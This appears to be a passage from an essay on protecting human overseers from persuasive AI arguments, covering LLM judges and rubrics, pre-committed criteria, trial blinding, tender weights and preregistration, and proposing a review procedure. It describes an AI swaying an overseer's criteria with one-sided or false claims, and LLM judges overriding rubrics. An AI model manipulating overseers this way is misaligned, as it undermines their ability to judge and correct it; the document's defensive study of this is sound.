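The panel's help is limited because LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with simpler classifiers, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. Where the classifiers were most confidently wrong, more than 85 per cent of the LLM verdicts made the same error, compared with about half if the mistakes had been independent. On criteria with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with human raters. Agreement between two LLM judges using the same rubric is therefore much weaker confirmation than agreement between two people would seem to be.

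### Rubrics written by people and by models

If an LLM applies the rubric, it could also write it, which would save the overseer the work. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, compared the two options on 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about subjects such as coding, science and safety. They chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Two people wrote criteria for each request without seeing either answer, and a senior reviewer merged their lists into a few yes-or-no questions. LLM judges then picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human one. The table shows how often some of them agreed with the human preference:

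| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, these judges did little better than guessing and sometimes worse, as expected when the worse answer often looks better. Rubrics they wrote themselves helped somewhat, and human-written rubrics added another 22 to 28 points across the seven judges tested. Sampling more model-written criteria or refining them repeatedly barely changed the results, whereas two human-written criteria per request raised Gemini 3 Flash to 75.4 per cent.

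Most of the difference comes from what the models' rubrics leave out. They recovered only 26 to 54 per cent of the human criteria, and more than half of their items matched no human criterion. In one example, a user asked how much 120,000 would earn in savings over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, and so rewarded an answer that used a made-up rate of 3 per cent.

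This is the best evidence that criteria written before anyone reads the answers can overcome persuasive presentation. It also weakens the claim, drawn from the criteria drift study, that nobody can fully determine criteria before judging outputs. The rubrics were incomplete, but they raised judges' accuracy from about half to more than 80 per cent. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because both the people and the models wrote their rubrics from the request alone. Zhang and colleagues also tested the human rubrics against other models' answers as a quality check. The rubrics and the preferences they predict both express human taste, so they should agree to some extent.

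Even with a good human rubric, the judges did not always apply it. In one override, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code, and the judge noted that the second answer lacked it but chose that answer anyway for its better explanation. In another case, both answers failed an essential requirement, and the judge chose the one that met more of the remaining criteria, as if the essential requirement counted no more than the others. When two answers about drinking water met every criterion, a judge broke the tie with its own criterion about healthy hydration. A computer program could prevent all three errors by taking the judge's yes-or-no verdicts, rejecting any answer that fails an essential requirement, and reporting any ties.

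### One criterion at a time

A judge can read the whole rubric at once or answer each criterion in a separate request. Separate requests should prevent one strong quality from raising all the other scores, as in Kahneman's army interviews. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer separate judgments for this reason. They ran their LLM judges both ways on 5,003 answer-criterion pairs, and their conclusions about replacing LLM judges with classifiers held in both cases, though this does not show which method is more accurate.

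Other recent results give little reason to expect a large gain from judging criteria in separate requests. In the self-preference study, judges that saw one criterion at a time favoured their own outputs slightly more than judges that saw all of them. The researchers suggest that a narrow question may make it easier to rationalise a failure. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of having LLMs grade essays, biology answers and responses to harmful requests. A single rubric in one prompt worked best, cutting the average distance from the experts' grades by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with existing automatic graders. Breaking the criteria down into smaller ones did consistently worse than simpler methods. This is only indirect evidence against separate requests, because splitting a criterion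 into parts differs from judging each existing criterion separately.

Dev and colleagues suggest that grading against a list of items may help with smaller models or long lists of criteria. For a short rubric, a sensible default is to let the judge read all the criteria but require a separate verdict and quotation for each, so that a person can check every verdict against the text.

### The experiment with human judges

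No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to fix a rubric before reading an AI's arguments. Among the closest, the police-chief and child-care experiments had people commit in advance but did not involve an AI. In the confirmation bias experiment, people read an AI's answer but committed only to a probability. RubricBench had good rubrics, written without sight of the answers, but its judges were LLMs.

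The hospital's choice would suit such an experiment. Every participant would read the same facts about plans A and B, together with an AI's argument for one of the plans, chosen at random. If the argument only makes a case from facts that everyone has, the verdict should not depend on which plan the AI happened to support. The researchers would measure the swing, the share of people who choose plan B when the AI argues for it minus the share who choose B when the AI argues for A. They would assign people at random to one of four groups:

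- People who write no criteria.
- People who write criteria and weights after reading the argument but before choosing.
- People who write them before reading and then choose freely.
- People who write them before reading, score the plans, and have a formula choose.

Writing criteria at any point may make people think harder, so the group that writes them after reading is needed to show that the timing matters. Comparing the two groups that write beforehand would show how much people override their own weights.

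The arguments should also be of different kinds. One might claim only that a year of delay matters more than people think. Another might include a false claim, such as that plan B keeps the old system running as a backup. A third might include a true and important fact that the plans omitted. If fixed weights work as intended, they should reduce the effect of the argument about delay and leave the effect of the false claim about the same. If people who fixed their weights also resist the false claim, the exercise has probably made them more careful in general. If they ignore the true fact as well, it has made them stubborn, and the hospital would be protected from persuasion but miss things it needs to know.

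Suppose that, without criteria, 60 per cent of people choose whichever plan the AI supports, for a swing of 20 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of fixed weights, a comparison of two groups on one kind of argument would need about 770 people if the weights remove the swing entirely, and about 3,000 if they halve it. That is feasible, given that nearly 7,000 people took part in the persuasion experiments against expert humans. Participants should also rate the importance of the criteria again at the end, as the students in the job-offer experiments did, because an argument may shift people's weights without changing their verdicts.

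## When criteria may change after exposure

An AI's argument can contain an important fact that the overseer did not know when she wrote her criteria. It would be foolish of her to ignore it, so she must sometimes be allowed to change the criteria after she starts reading. Medical regulators, the European Union's highest court and psychologists who preregister their studies have all had to decide which late changes to accept. Their rules suggest a procedure for overseers, though nobody has tested it.

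### Correcting a principle by its cases

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the rules of logic and particular inferences justify each other. If a rule produces an inference that people refuse to accept, they amend the rule, and if an inference breaks a rule that they refuse to amend, they reject the inference. John Rawls applied this method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called it reflective equilibrium when a person's principles and her judgments about cases fit together.

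Suppose a woman believes that people must always keep their promises, then remembers promising to return a knife to a neighbour who is now threatening to stab his brother. She should change her principle, even though she fixed it before she knew about the case. The hospital's overseer is in a similar position when she writes down "safety, cost and speed", because she has not yet tried the list on an actual plan. Some of the criteria drift among people who grade AI outputs may be legitimate correction of this kind.

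However, Goodman's method does not settle whether to revise the criteria or the judgment when they conflict. If plan B loses on the overseer's criteria but still seems better to her, either the criteria or her impression could be wrong, and an eloquent argument for B will make her more likely to blame the criteria. Rawls dealt with part of this problem by counting only "considered judgments", which exclude those people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. It would be natural to also exclude an impression that an overseer forms minutes after reading a persuasive case for one plan.

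Even careful reflection can lead to the wrong conclusion. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett (1980) objected to Goodman that many people would accept the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of reds on a roulette wheel makes black more likely, as a rule that fits their judgments. Similarly, an overseer's new criteria and new verdict may fit together because the same argument produced both, so she needs some other way to tell whether a revision is sound.

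### Clinical trials before and after unblinding

In a blinded trial, the researchers do not know which patients received the drug until they "break the blind" at the end. Under ICH E9, the main international guideline on the statistics of such trials (European Medicines Agency, *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, 1998), researchers may review the data after the last measurement, with the treatments still hidden, and update their analysis plan. They should finalise the plan before they break the blind, and record both dates. To change a principal feature of the analysis, they have to amend the trial's protocol, and only analyses in the protocol or its amendments can count as confirmatory.

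Suppose one hospital in a blood-pressure trial reports impossible readings because it used a faulty device. If the researchers exclude that hospital before they learn which patients got the drug, they cannot know whether the exclusion makes the drug look better. If they exclude it afterward, they may be equally right about the device, but they could have chosen the exclusion for its effect on the result, and readers will wonder whether they would have looked for a fault if the drug had done well there.

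More recent guidance sets the same cutoff. *Safeguard Blinding in Data Governance* (2025), a guide from the industry groups ACRO and TransCelerate, quotes current international rules that researchers should document the full analysis plan before they know the results, and should define who may see unblinded information.

An overseer normally has no blind period, because the plans and the arguments arrive together. She could create one by asking a colleague to read the plans first and list the ways they differ, such as in staff training or the ability to go back to the old software, without revealing which plan does better on each. She could then add criteria from the list before reading anything else, without knowing which plan they favour. The colleague should draw the list from the plans themselves, since the AI's arguments will stress only some of the differences.

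Researchers can also change a trial after seeing results if they planned how to do so. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 guidance defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on data accumulating in the trial. For example, a trial might start with two doses and drop the weaker one halfway. Planning lets statisticians correct for the extra look at the data. If researchers test a useless drug at the usual 5 per cent level halfway through and again at the end, they have about an 8 per cent chance of at least one false positive. If they plan both tests, they can use a stricter level of about 2.9 per cent for each, which keeps the overall chance at 5 per cent.

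The overseer can also write conditional criteria before seeing the AI's arguments. She might record that a tenth of the total weight moves from safety to speed if the supplier will stop security updates for the old software within a year. Plan B would then win, but the AI can trigger the change only by citing a fact that she can check with the supplier. This method is limited to developments she can anticipate.

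### How often trials switch outcomes

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared the outcomes that researchers specified before their trials began with the outcomes they reported. The study covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline that allows researchers to change their outcomes if they declare the changes in the paper and give reasons.

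In 58 of the 67 trials (87 per cent), the researchers broke the guideline. They correctly reported 76 per cent of the primary outcomes they had specified and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial, and declared only about 14 per cent of all the outcomes they added. Changes to the analysis can go unexplained too. *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses*, a review of randomised trials, lists 89 such cases, including 13 in which researchers changed the statistical model and 12 in which they excluded additional patients.

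Goldacre and colleagues counted every openly declared change as correct and did not judge anyone's reasons, so their figures measure undisclosed changes, whether or not they were justified. Some were sensible. One team had planned to report the length of hospital stays, but reported it separately for survivors and for patients who died, because a treatment that killed patients early would otherwise have seemed to shorten their stays. The team explained this only in reply to a correction letter. Other changes look less innocent. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found eight studies that had checked the direction of switching, and the switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in half of the trials.

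The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine*, one of the five journals, objected that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", since planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones. They are right, but the guideline already allows such changes if researchers disclose them. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. In a second *COMPare* paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues studied the researchers' replies and found that only eight teams clearly and publicly acknowledged a specific discrepancy.

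Researchers were allowed to change a standard openly but, like the psychologists who earned preregistration badges, they did not always do so. Checking was also slow, at one to seven hours per trial, and sometimes there was no single standard to check against. One trial had three different sets of planned outcomes across two registries and a protocol from about the same time. An overseer who keeps her criteria in an email, a spreadsheet and the instructions for an LLM judge could easily end up with three versions too, and use whichever favors the plan she has come to like.

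### Weights in public tenders

Public buyers in the European Union compare bids, much as the overseer compares plans. Article 67 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) requires them to state the relative weight of each award criterion in the tender documents, unless price alone decides. They may give each weight as a range, or list the criteria in order of importance if they have objective reasons for not setting weights.

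Letting weights vary within a range gives less protection than it seems to. If the overseer allows safety to count for 0.45 to 0.55 and speed for 0.15 to 0.25, plan A wins 6.5 to 6.05 at one end and plan B wins 6.35 to 6.1 at the other. So an argument can decide the outcome without moving her outside the range. But the range is a useful test, because she learns from it that the verdict depends on weights she was unsure about.

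The Court of Justice has drawn a line between late weights that change the standard and those that fill in its details. In *Lianakis* (2008), a Greek authority had published three criteria in order of importance, and its committee set their weights at 60, 20 and 20 per cent only when it evaluated the bids. The Court ruled that authorities may not apply weights and sub-criteria that they set after publication without telling the bidders. Yet in *ATI EAC* (2005), about a contract for bus services in Italy, it had let a jury divide the points for a published criterion among that criterion's published subheadings. The Court of Justice's judgment in *TNS Dimarso* (2016) repeats the three conditions for setting such sub-weights after the deadline for bids. The late decision:

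- must not alter the published award criteria;
- must not contain anything that could have affected how companies prepared their bids, had they known of it;
- must not rest on matters likely to lead to discrimination against one of the bidders.

*TNS Dimarso* was about a scoring scale. The Flemish Region wanted a large housing survey and gave quality and price 50 points each. Its committee then rated quality as high, satisfactory or low. Three of the four bids received "high", so price alone decided between them. The Court thought the procedure could give price decisive weight, and left the Belgian court to check. It held that an authority need not publish its evaluation method, but should in principle fix the method before opening the bids. The authority may fix it later if, for demonstrable reasons, it cannot do so before then. Either way, the method may not alter the criteria or their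 weights.

Suppose one bid deserves 95 for quality and 80 for price, and another deserves 75 and 90. With equal weights, the first wins 87.5 to 82.5. If the committee rates the quality of both as "high", the second wins because it is cheaper. The published weights have not changed, but quality no longer distinguishes the two bids.

The same thing could happen at the hospital. After reading the case for plan B, the overseer might replace her ten-point safety scale with "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and call both A's 8 and B's 5 acceptable. Safety would keep its weight of 0.5 but no longer separate the plans, so cost and speed would decide, and B would win on those by 3.7 to 2.3. She might sincerely call the new scale a clarification, so she needs to judge a change by its effect on the scores as well as by its description.

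Bevan Brittan's *Disclosure of evaluation methodology in public procurements*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the Court did not go as far as its own adviser had urged and left some difficult questions open. Sanchez-Graells's *Tender evaluation & risk of illegally introducing new award criteria via comments* discusses how losing bidders may read the reasons for a score as proof of criteria that the buyer never published. A colleague could read the overseer's notes in the same way. If the overseer repeatedly praises plan B for its ambition, ambition has probably become one of her criteria.

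These rules exist mainly to give companies an equal chance, which matters less when one AI system wrote both plans. The condition about how companies prepare their bids is still useful. If the overseer adds a criterion after reading, plan A may do badly on it only because nobody asked the AI to address it. A public buyer would have to restart the tender to fix this, which is expensive, but the overseer can have the AI revise both plans under the new criteria in a few minutes.

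### Reporting changes to a preregistration

Psychologists have developed ways to disclose changes to a research plan when nobody can forbid them. *Update your preregistration*, a guide to the PsychArchives repository, lets researchers file a new version with a new timestamp as long as they have not had access to the data, and the old version stays on record. Once they have had access, they report deviations instead. Willroth and Atherton (2024) also advise researchers not to update a preregistration once they know the results. They offer a table in which researchers state the type, reason and timing of each deviation, quote the original wording, and explain how the change may affect readers' interpretation. Where possible, researchers should report the results of both the planned and the changed analysis.

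Willroth and Atherton consider a deviation justifiable if the researchers could not do the analysis without it, or if it unequivocally improves the research. Otherwise, they suggest keeping the plan and adding the alternative as a supplement. In an example from their own work, they had planned to divide participants' ages by ten but did not, which changed only the units of the results. They also surveyed 34 journal editors. On average, the editors thought that a disclosed deviation made no difference to their view of a paper or slightly improved it, while an undisclosed one damaged it badly. The cases were hypothetical, and most of the 170 editors they contacted did not take part. If the result is right, though, authors have less to fear from disclosing deviations than they may think.

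Lakens accepts more kinds of change. His *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) gives examples involving unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, assumptions that turn out to be false, and auxiliary hypotheses (background claims that a test relies on) that fail. He asks how a change affects the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion, and notes that it can improve both. Suppose the overseer finds that the plans' cost figures omit the annual licence fee. Adding the fee departs from her scoring instructions but makes the cost score more accurate.

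Rubin (2025) objects that once a preregistered procedure allows deviations, it no longer gives readers a clearer view of how severe the test was. If researchers change the analysis whenever the data seem to justify it, nobody can calculate how often the whole procedure would produce a false positive. This is also a serious problem for an overseer. If she accepts every revision that seems sound to her, a persuasive AI only has to make its revision seem sound, and her original weights become little more than a record of where she started.

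*Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), a blog post on the philosophy of statistics, broadly sides with Lakens but accepts that some claims found by searching can still face a hard test. If the police compare a crime-scene sample with many thousands of DNA profiles and find one match, the search does not make the match worthless, because it also ruled out nearly everyone else. Similarly, it matters little that the overseer first heard about the end of security updates from the AI, provided that she asks the supplier, whose answer would have exposed a false claim.

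### A rule that its author can repeal

Disclosing a change also doesn't show that it is sound. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one developer may not make the world safer if less careful rivals carry on. The title of Transformer's article on the change, *The end of voluntary pauses*, suggests how critics saw it. The natural criticism is that such a pledge matters only when it is hard to keep, and that competition was foreseeable when Anthropic made it. The pressure came from competition, not from an AI system's argument,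 so hiding such arguments from the people who set the policy would not have relieved it. The change was public and dated, but Anthropic could amend the pledge that was meant to restrain it.

### A procedure for overseers

The following procedure is a proposal, built from the rules above:

1. Before reading, the overseer gives a colleague a dated copy of her criteria, scoring levels, weights and decision rule. Only this copy counts.
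2. If she wants to change something after reading, she writes down the change, the fact or passage that prompted it, and whether it is a clarification, the correction of an error, a missing criterion or a new weight.
3. She scores every plan under both the old and the new version, and keeps both sets of scores.
4. If the two versions give different verdicts, she refers the change to someone who has not read the AI's argument. If they agree, she records the change and carries on.

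Classifying the change tells her what to check:

| Change | Example at the hospital | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | "Some hours" without records means more than two | Does the new wording narrow or erase a gap between the plans? |
| Error | The cost figures omit licence fees | Has she corrected both plans? |
| Missing criterion | The ability to return to the old software | Would someone who has not read the argument include it? What else is missing? |
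| New weight | Speed counts for more because security updates end in June | Is the fact true, and does it justify a change of this size? |

A dated email to a colleague is probably enough for a hospital, but some parties do not trust each other's records. *ERC-8412*, a draft Ethereum blockchain standard under discussion on a developer forum, is meant for people who pay AI agents for work. Before any work exists, the buyer publishes a digest of the acceptance criteria, a short code calculated from their text that changes if the text does. The blockchain shows that the digest came first. The buyer also marks each criterion as required or waivable, and the software rejects a verdict of "satisfied" if a required criterion is unmet. The proposal cites the *COMPare* project to argue that a registry is not enough if nobody compares the plan with the report.

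This kind of record proves only that the criteria came before the work. The rules may still contain mistakes that nobody notices until a case comes up. One forum participant described work that met every required criterion and one of two optional ones, while the second optional criterion did not apply. If the buyer required at least two optional criteria, the draft's rules would have forbidden every verdict.

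### Adding reversibility

Suppose the AI's case for plan B points out that the hospital could return to the old software in a day by restoring a single copy of its records. Halfway through plan A, the records would be split between two systems and hard to merge. The overseer had not thought of this. She adds reversibility with a weight of 0.2 and multiplies her old weights by 0.8, so that they still add up to 1. She gives plan A 3 for reversibility and plan B 9:

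- Plan A: 0.8 × 6.3 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.64
- Plan B: 0.8 × 6.2 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.76

Plan A had won by 0.1 and now loses by 1.12, so the change goes to the reviewer. There is no point in arguing over whether the weight should be 0.2 or 0.1, because Plan B wins at any weight above about 0.016. The decision depends on whether reversibility belongs among the criteria and whether the scores of 3 and 9 are right.

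The overseer should ask the reviewer without revealing which plan would benefit. She could write that the hospital is replacing its records software, list the existing criteria with their scoring levels, and ask how much the ability to go back should count and what else is missing. The reviewer needs the scoring levels to spot overlaps. For example, Plan A scores 8 for safety because the old system keeps running if the new one fails, and this may already cover part of what the overseer means by reversibility.

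She should ask what else is missing, because the AI has chosen which omission to point out. Suppose the reviewer also suggests staff training, and the overseer scores A at 9, since trainers can follow the change from ward to ward, and B at 3. If she gives reversibility and training a weight of 0.2 each and multiplies the old weights by 0.6, A wins by 6.18 to 6.12. Both additions are reasonable, but if she had added only reversibility, the one in the AI's argument, B would have won comfortably.

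The reviewer's approval covers only the criterion, so someone still has to check the scores. A colleague could check whether plan B keeps only a single copy of the records and ask the supplier whether the hospital could restore them in a day.

### Revisions that favour the AI's option

The direction of a revision is evidence about whether it is sound. Assume that, in 100 decisions, 20 bring sound revisions, half of which favour the option that the AI recommends. Another 10 bring unsound revisions, all in favour of that option because they come from the AI's persuasion:

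| | Favours the AI's option | Favours another option |
|---|---|---|
| Sound revisions | 10 | 10 |
| Unsound revisions | 10 | 0 |
| Share unsound | 50% | 0% |

Half of the 20 revisions that favour the AI's option are unsound, and all the revisions that don't favour it are sound. Suppose the hospital refers only those 20 to a reviewer, who rejects 8 of the 10 unsound ones and wrongly rejects 2 of the 10 sound ones. Mistakes fall from 10 to 4. The benefit depends on how common unsound revisions are, which nobody has measured. If only one of the 100 decisions brought an unsound revision, the same reviewer would do more harm than good, because she would block 2 sound revisions and, on average, less than one unsound one.

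The assumption that sound revisions split evenly also favours the argument, because an honest AI that usually recommends the better option will mostly bring up considerations that support that option. If 18 of the 20 sound revisions favoured the AI's option, the unsound share of all revisions favouring it would fall to 36 per cent, which would still justify a closer look. In practice, some revisions against the AI's option would also be unsound, because an overseer who dislikes AI systems can rationalise too. The procedure therefore refers any change that reverses the verdict, but a reviewer with little time should start with those that favour the AI's option.

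### A reviewer who knows too little

The most damaging objection to the procedure is that the reviewer lacks knowledge the argument supplied. A reviewer who has never moved patient records between systems may not realise that merging them is difficult, and so may reject a good criterion. Once someone has checked the relevant fact, the overseer can send it to the reviewer without the rest of the AI's case. For example, she might explain that merging split records would take about two weeks. The reviewer should not know the two plans, since anyone who does will see at once which one the criterion favours.

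Even a list of true facts can keep much of the persuasive effect of the AI's argument, because AI systems seem to persuade largely by supplying information. The overseer should send the reviewer only the facts that bear on the proposed change, and look for facts on the other side as well. Some arguments can't be reduced to a few facts. If the AI argues that the hospital should repair its old software instead of replacing it, the reviewer will have to read the argument to judge it, and will lose her independence. The hospital could then ask her to read an equally long case for replacement, but this protects her judgment less than not seeing the AI's argument would.

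### Sound changes that have to wait

The procedure also delays sound changes when they would reverse the verdict. A hospital choosing software for the next decade can wait two days, but an overseer who approves an AI agent's actions every few minutes can't. International rules for trials allow researchers to depart from the protocol without prior approval to remove an immediate hazard to patients. Similarly, an overseer could use a new criterion to block an action immediately, but wait for the reviewer before using one to approve an action, as with the "broken leg" exception for hiring formulas. This rule is a mistake when delaying approval is the greater danger, for instance if attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the old software.

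The hospital should also decide in advance what happens if the reviewer does not answer in time. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8412*, a participant noted that buyers would have to treat the work as unsatisfactory if a deadline passed during an appeal. He cited disputes on the betting site Polymarket, which took a median of 3.3 hours to resolve, but 88.5 hours if a second dispute sent them to a vote. About 12 per cent of disputed markets had at least two disputes. A deadline that suits ordinary cases would therefore pass before many of the hardest ones were resolved, and those would be decided by default.

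Organisations that judge AI outputs in batches can avoid most of the delay by applying a new criterion only from the next batch. Komarla and Szymanski (2026) propose something similar in *MERCI Cards* for AI systems in fields such as criminal justice. After each round of evaluation, experts may revise the rubric and weights for the next round, but must record every change of weight and the reason for it. No output then benefits from a change it prompted, although an AI system that makes the same argument in every batch would benefit from the second batch onwards. Komarla and Szymanski add that scores from different rounds are comparable only on criteria that have not changed.
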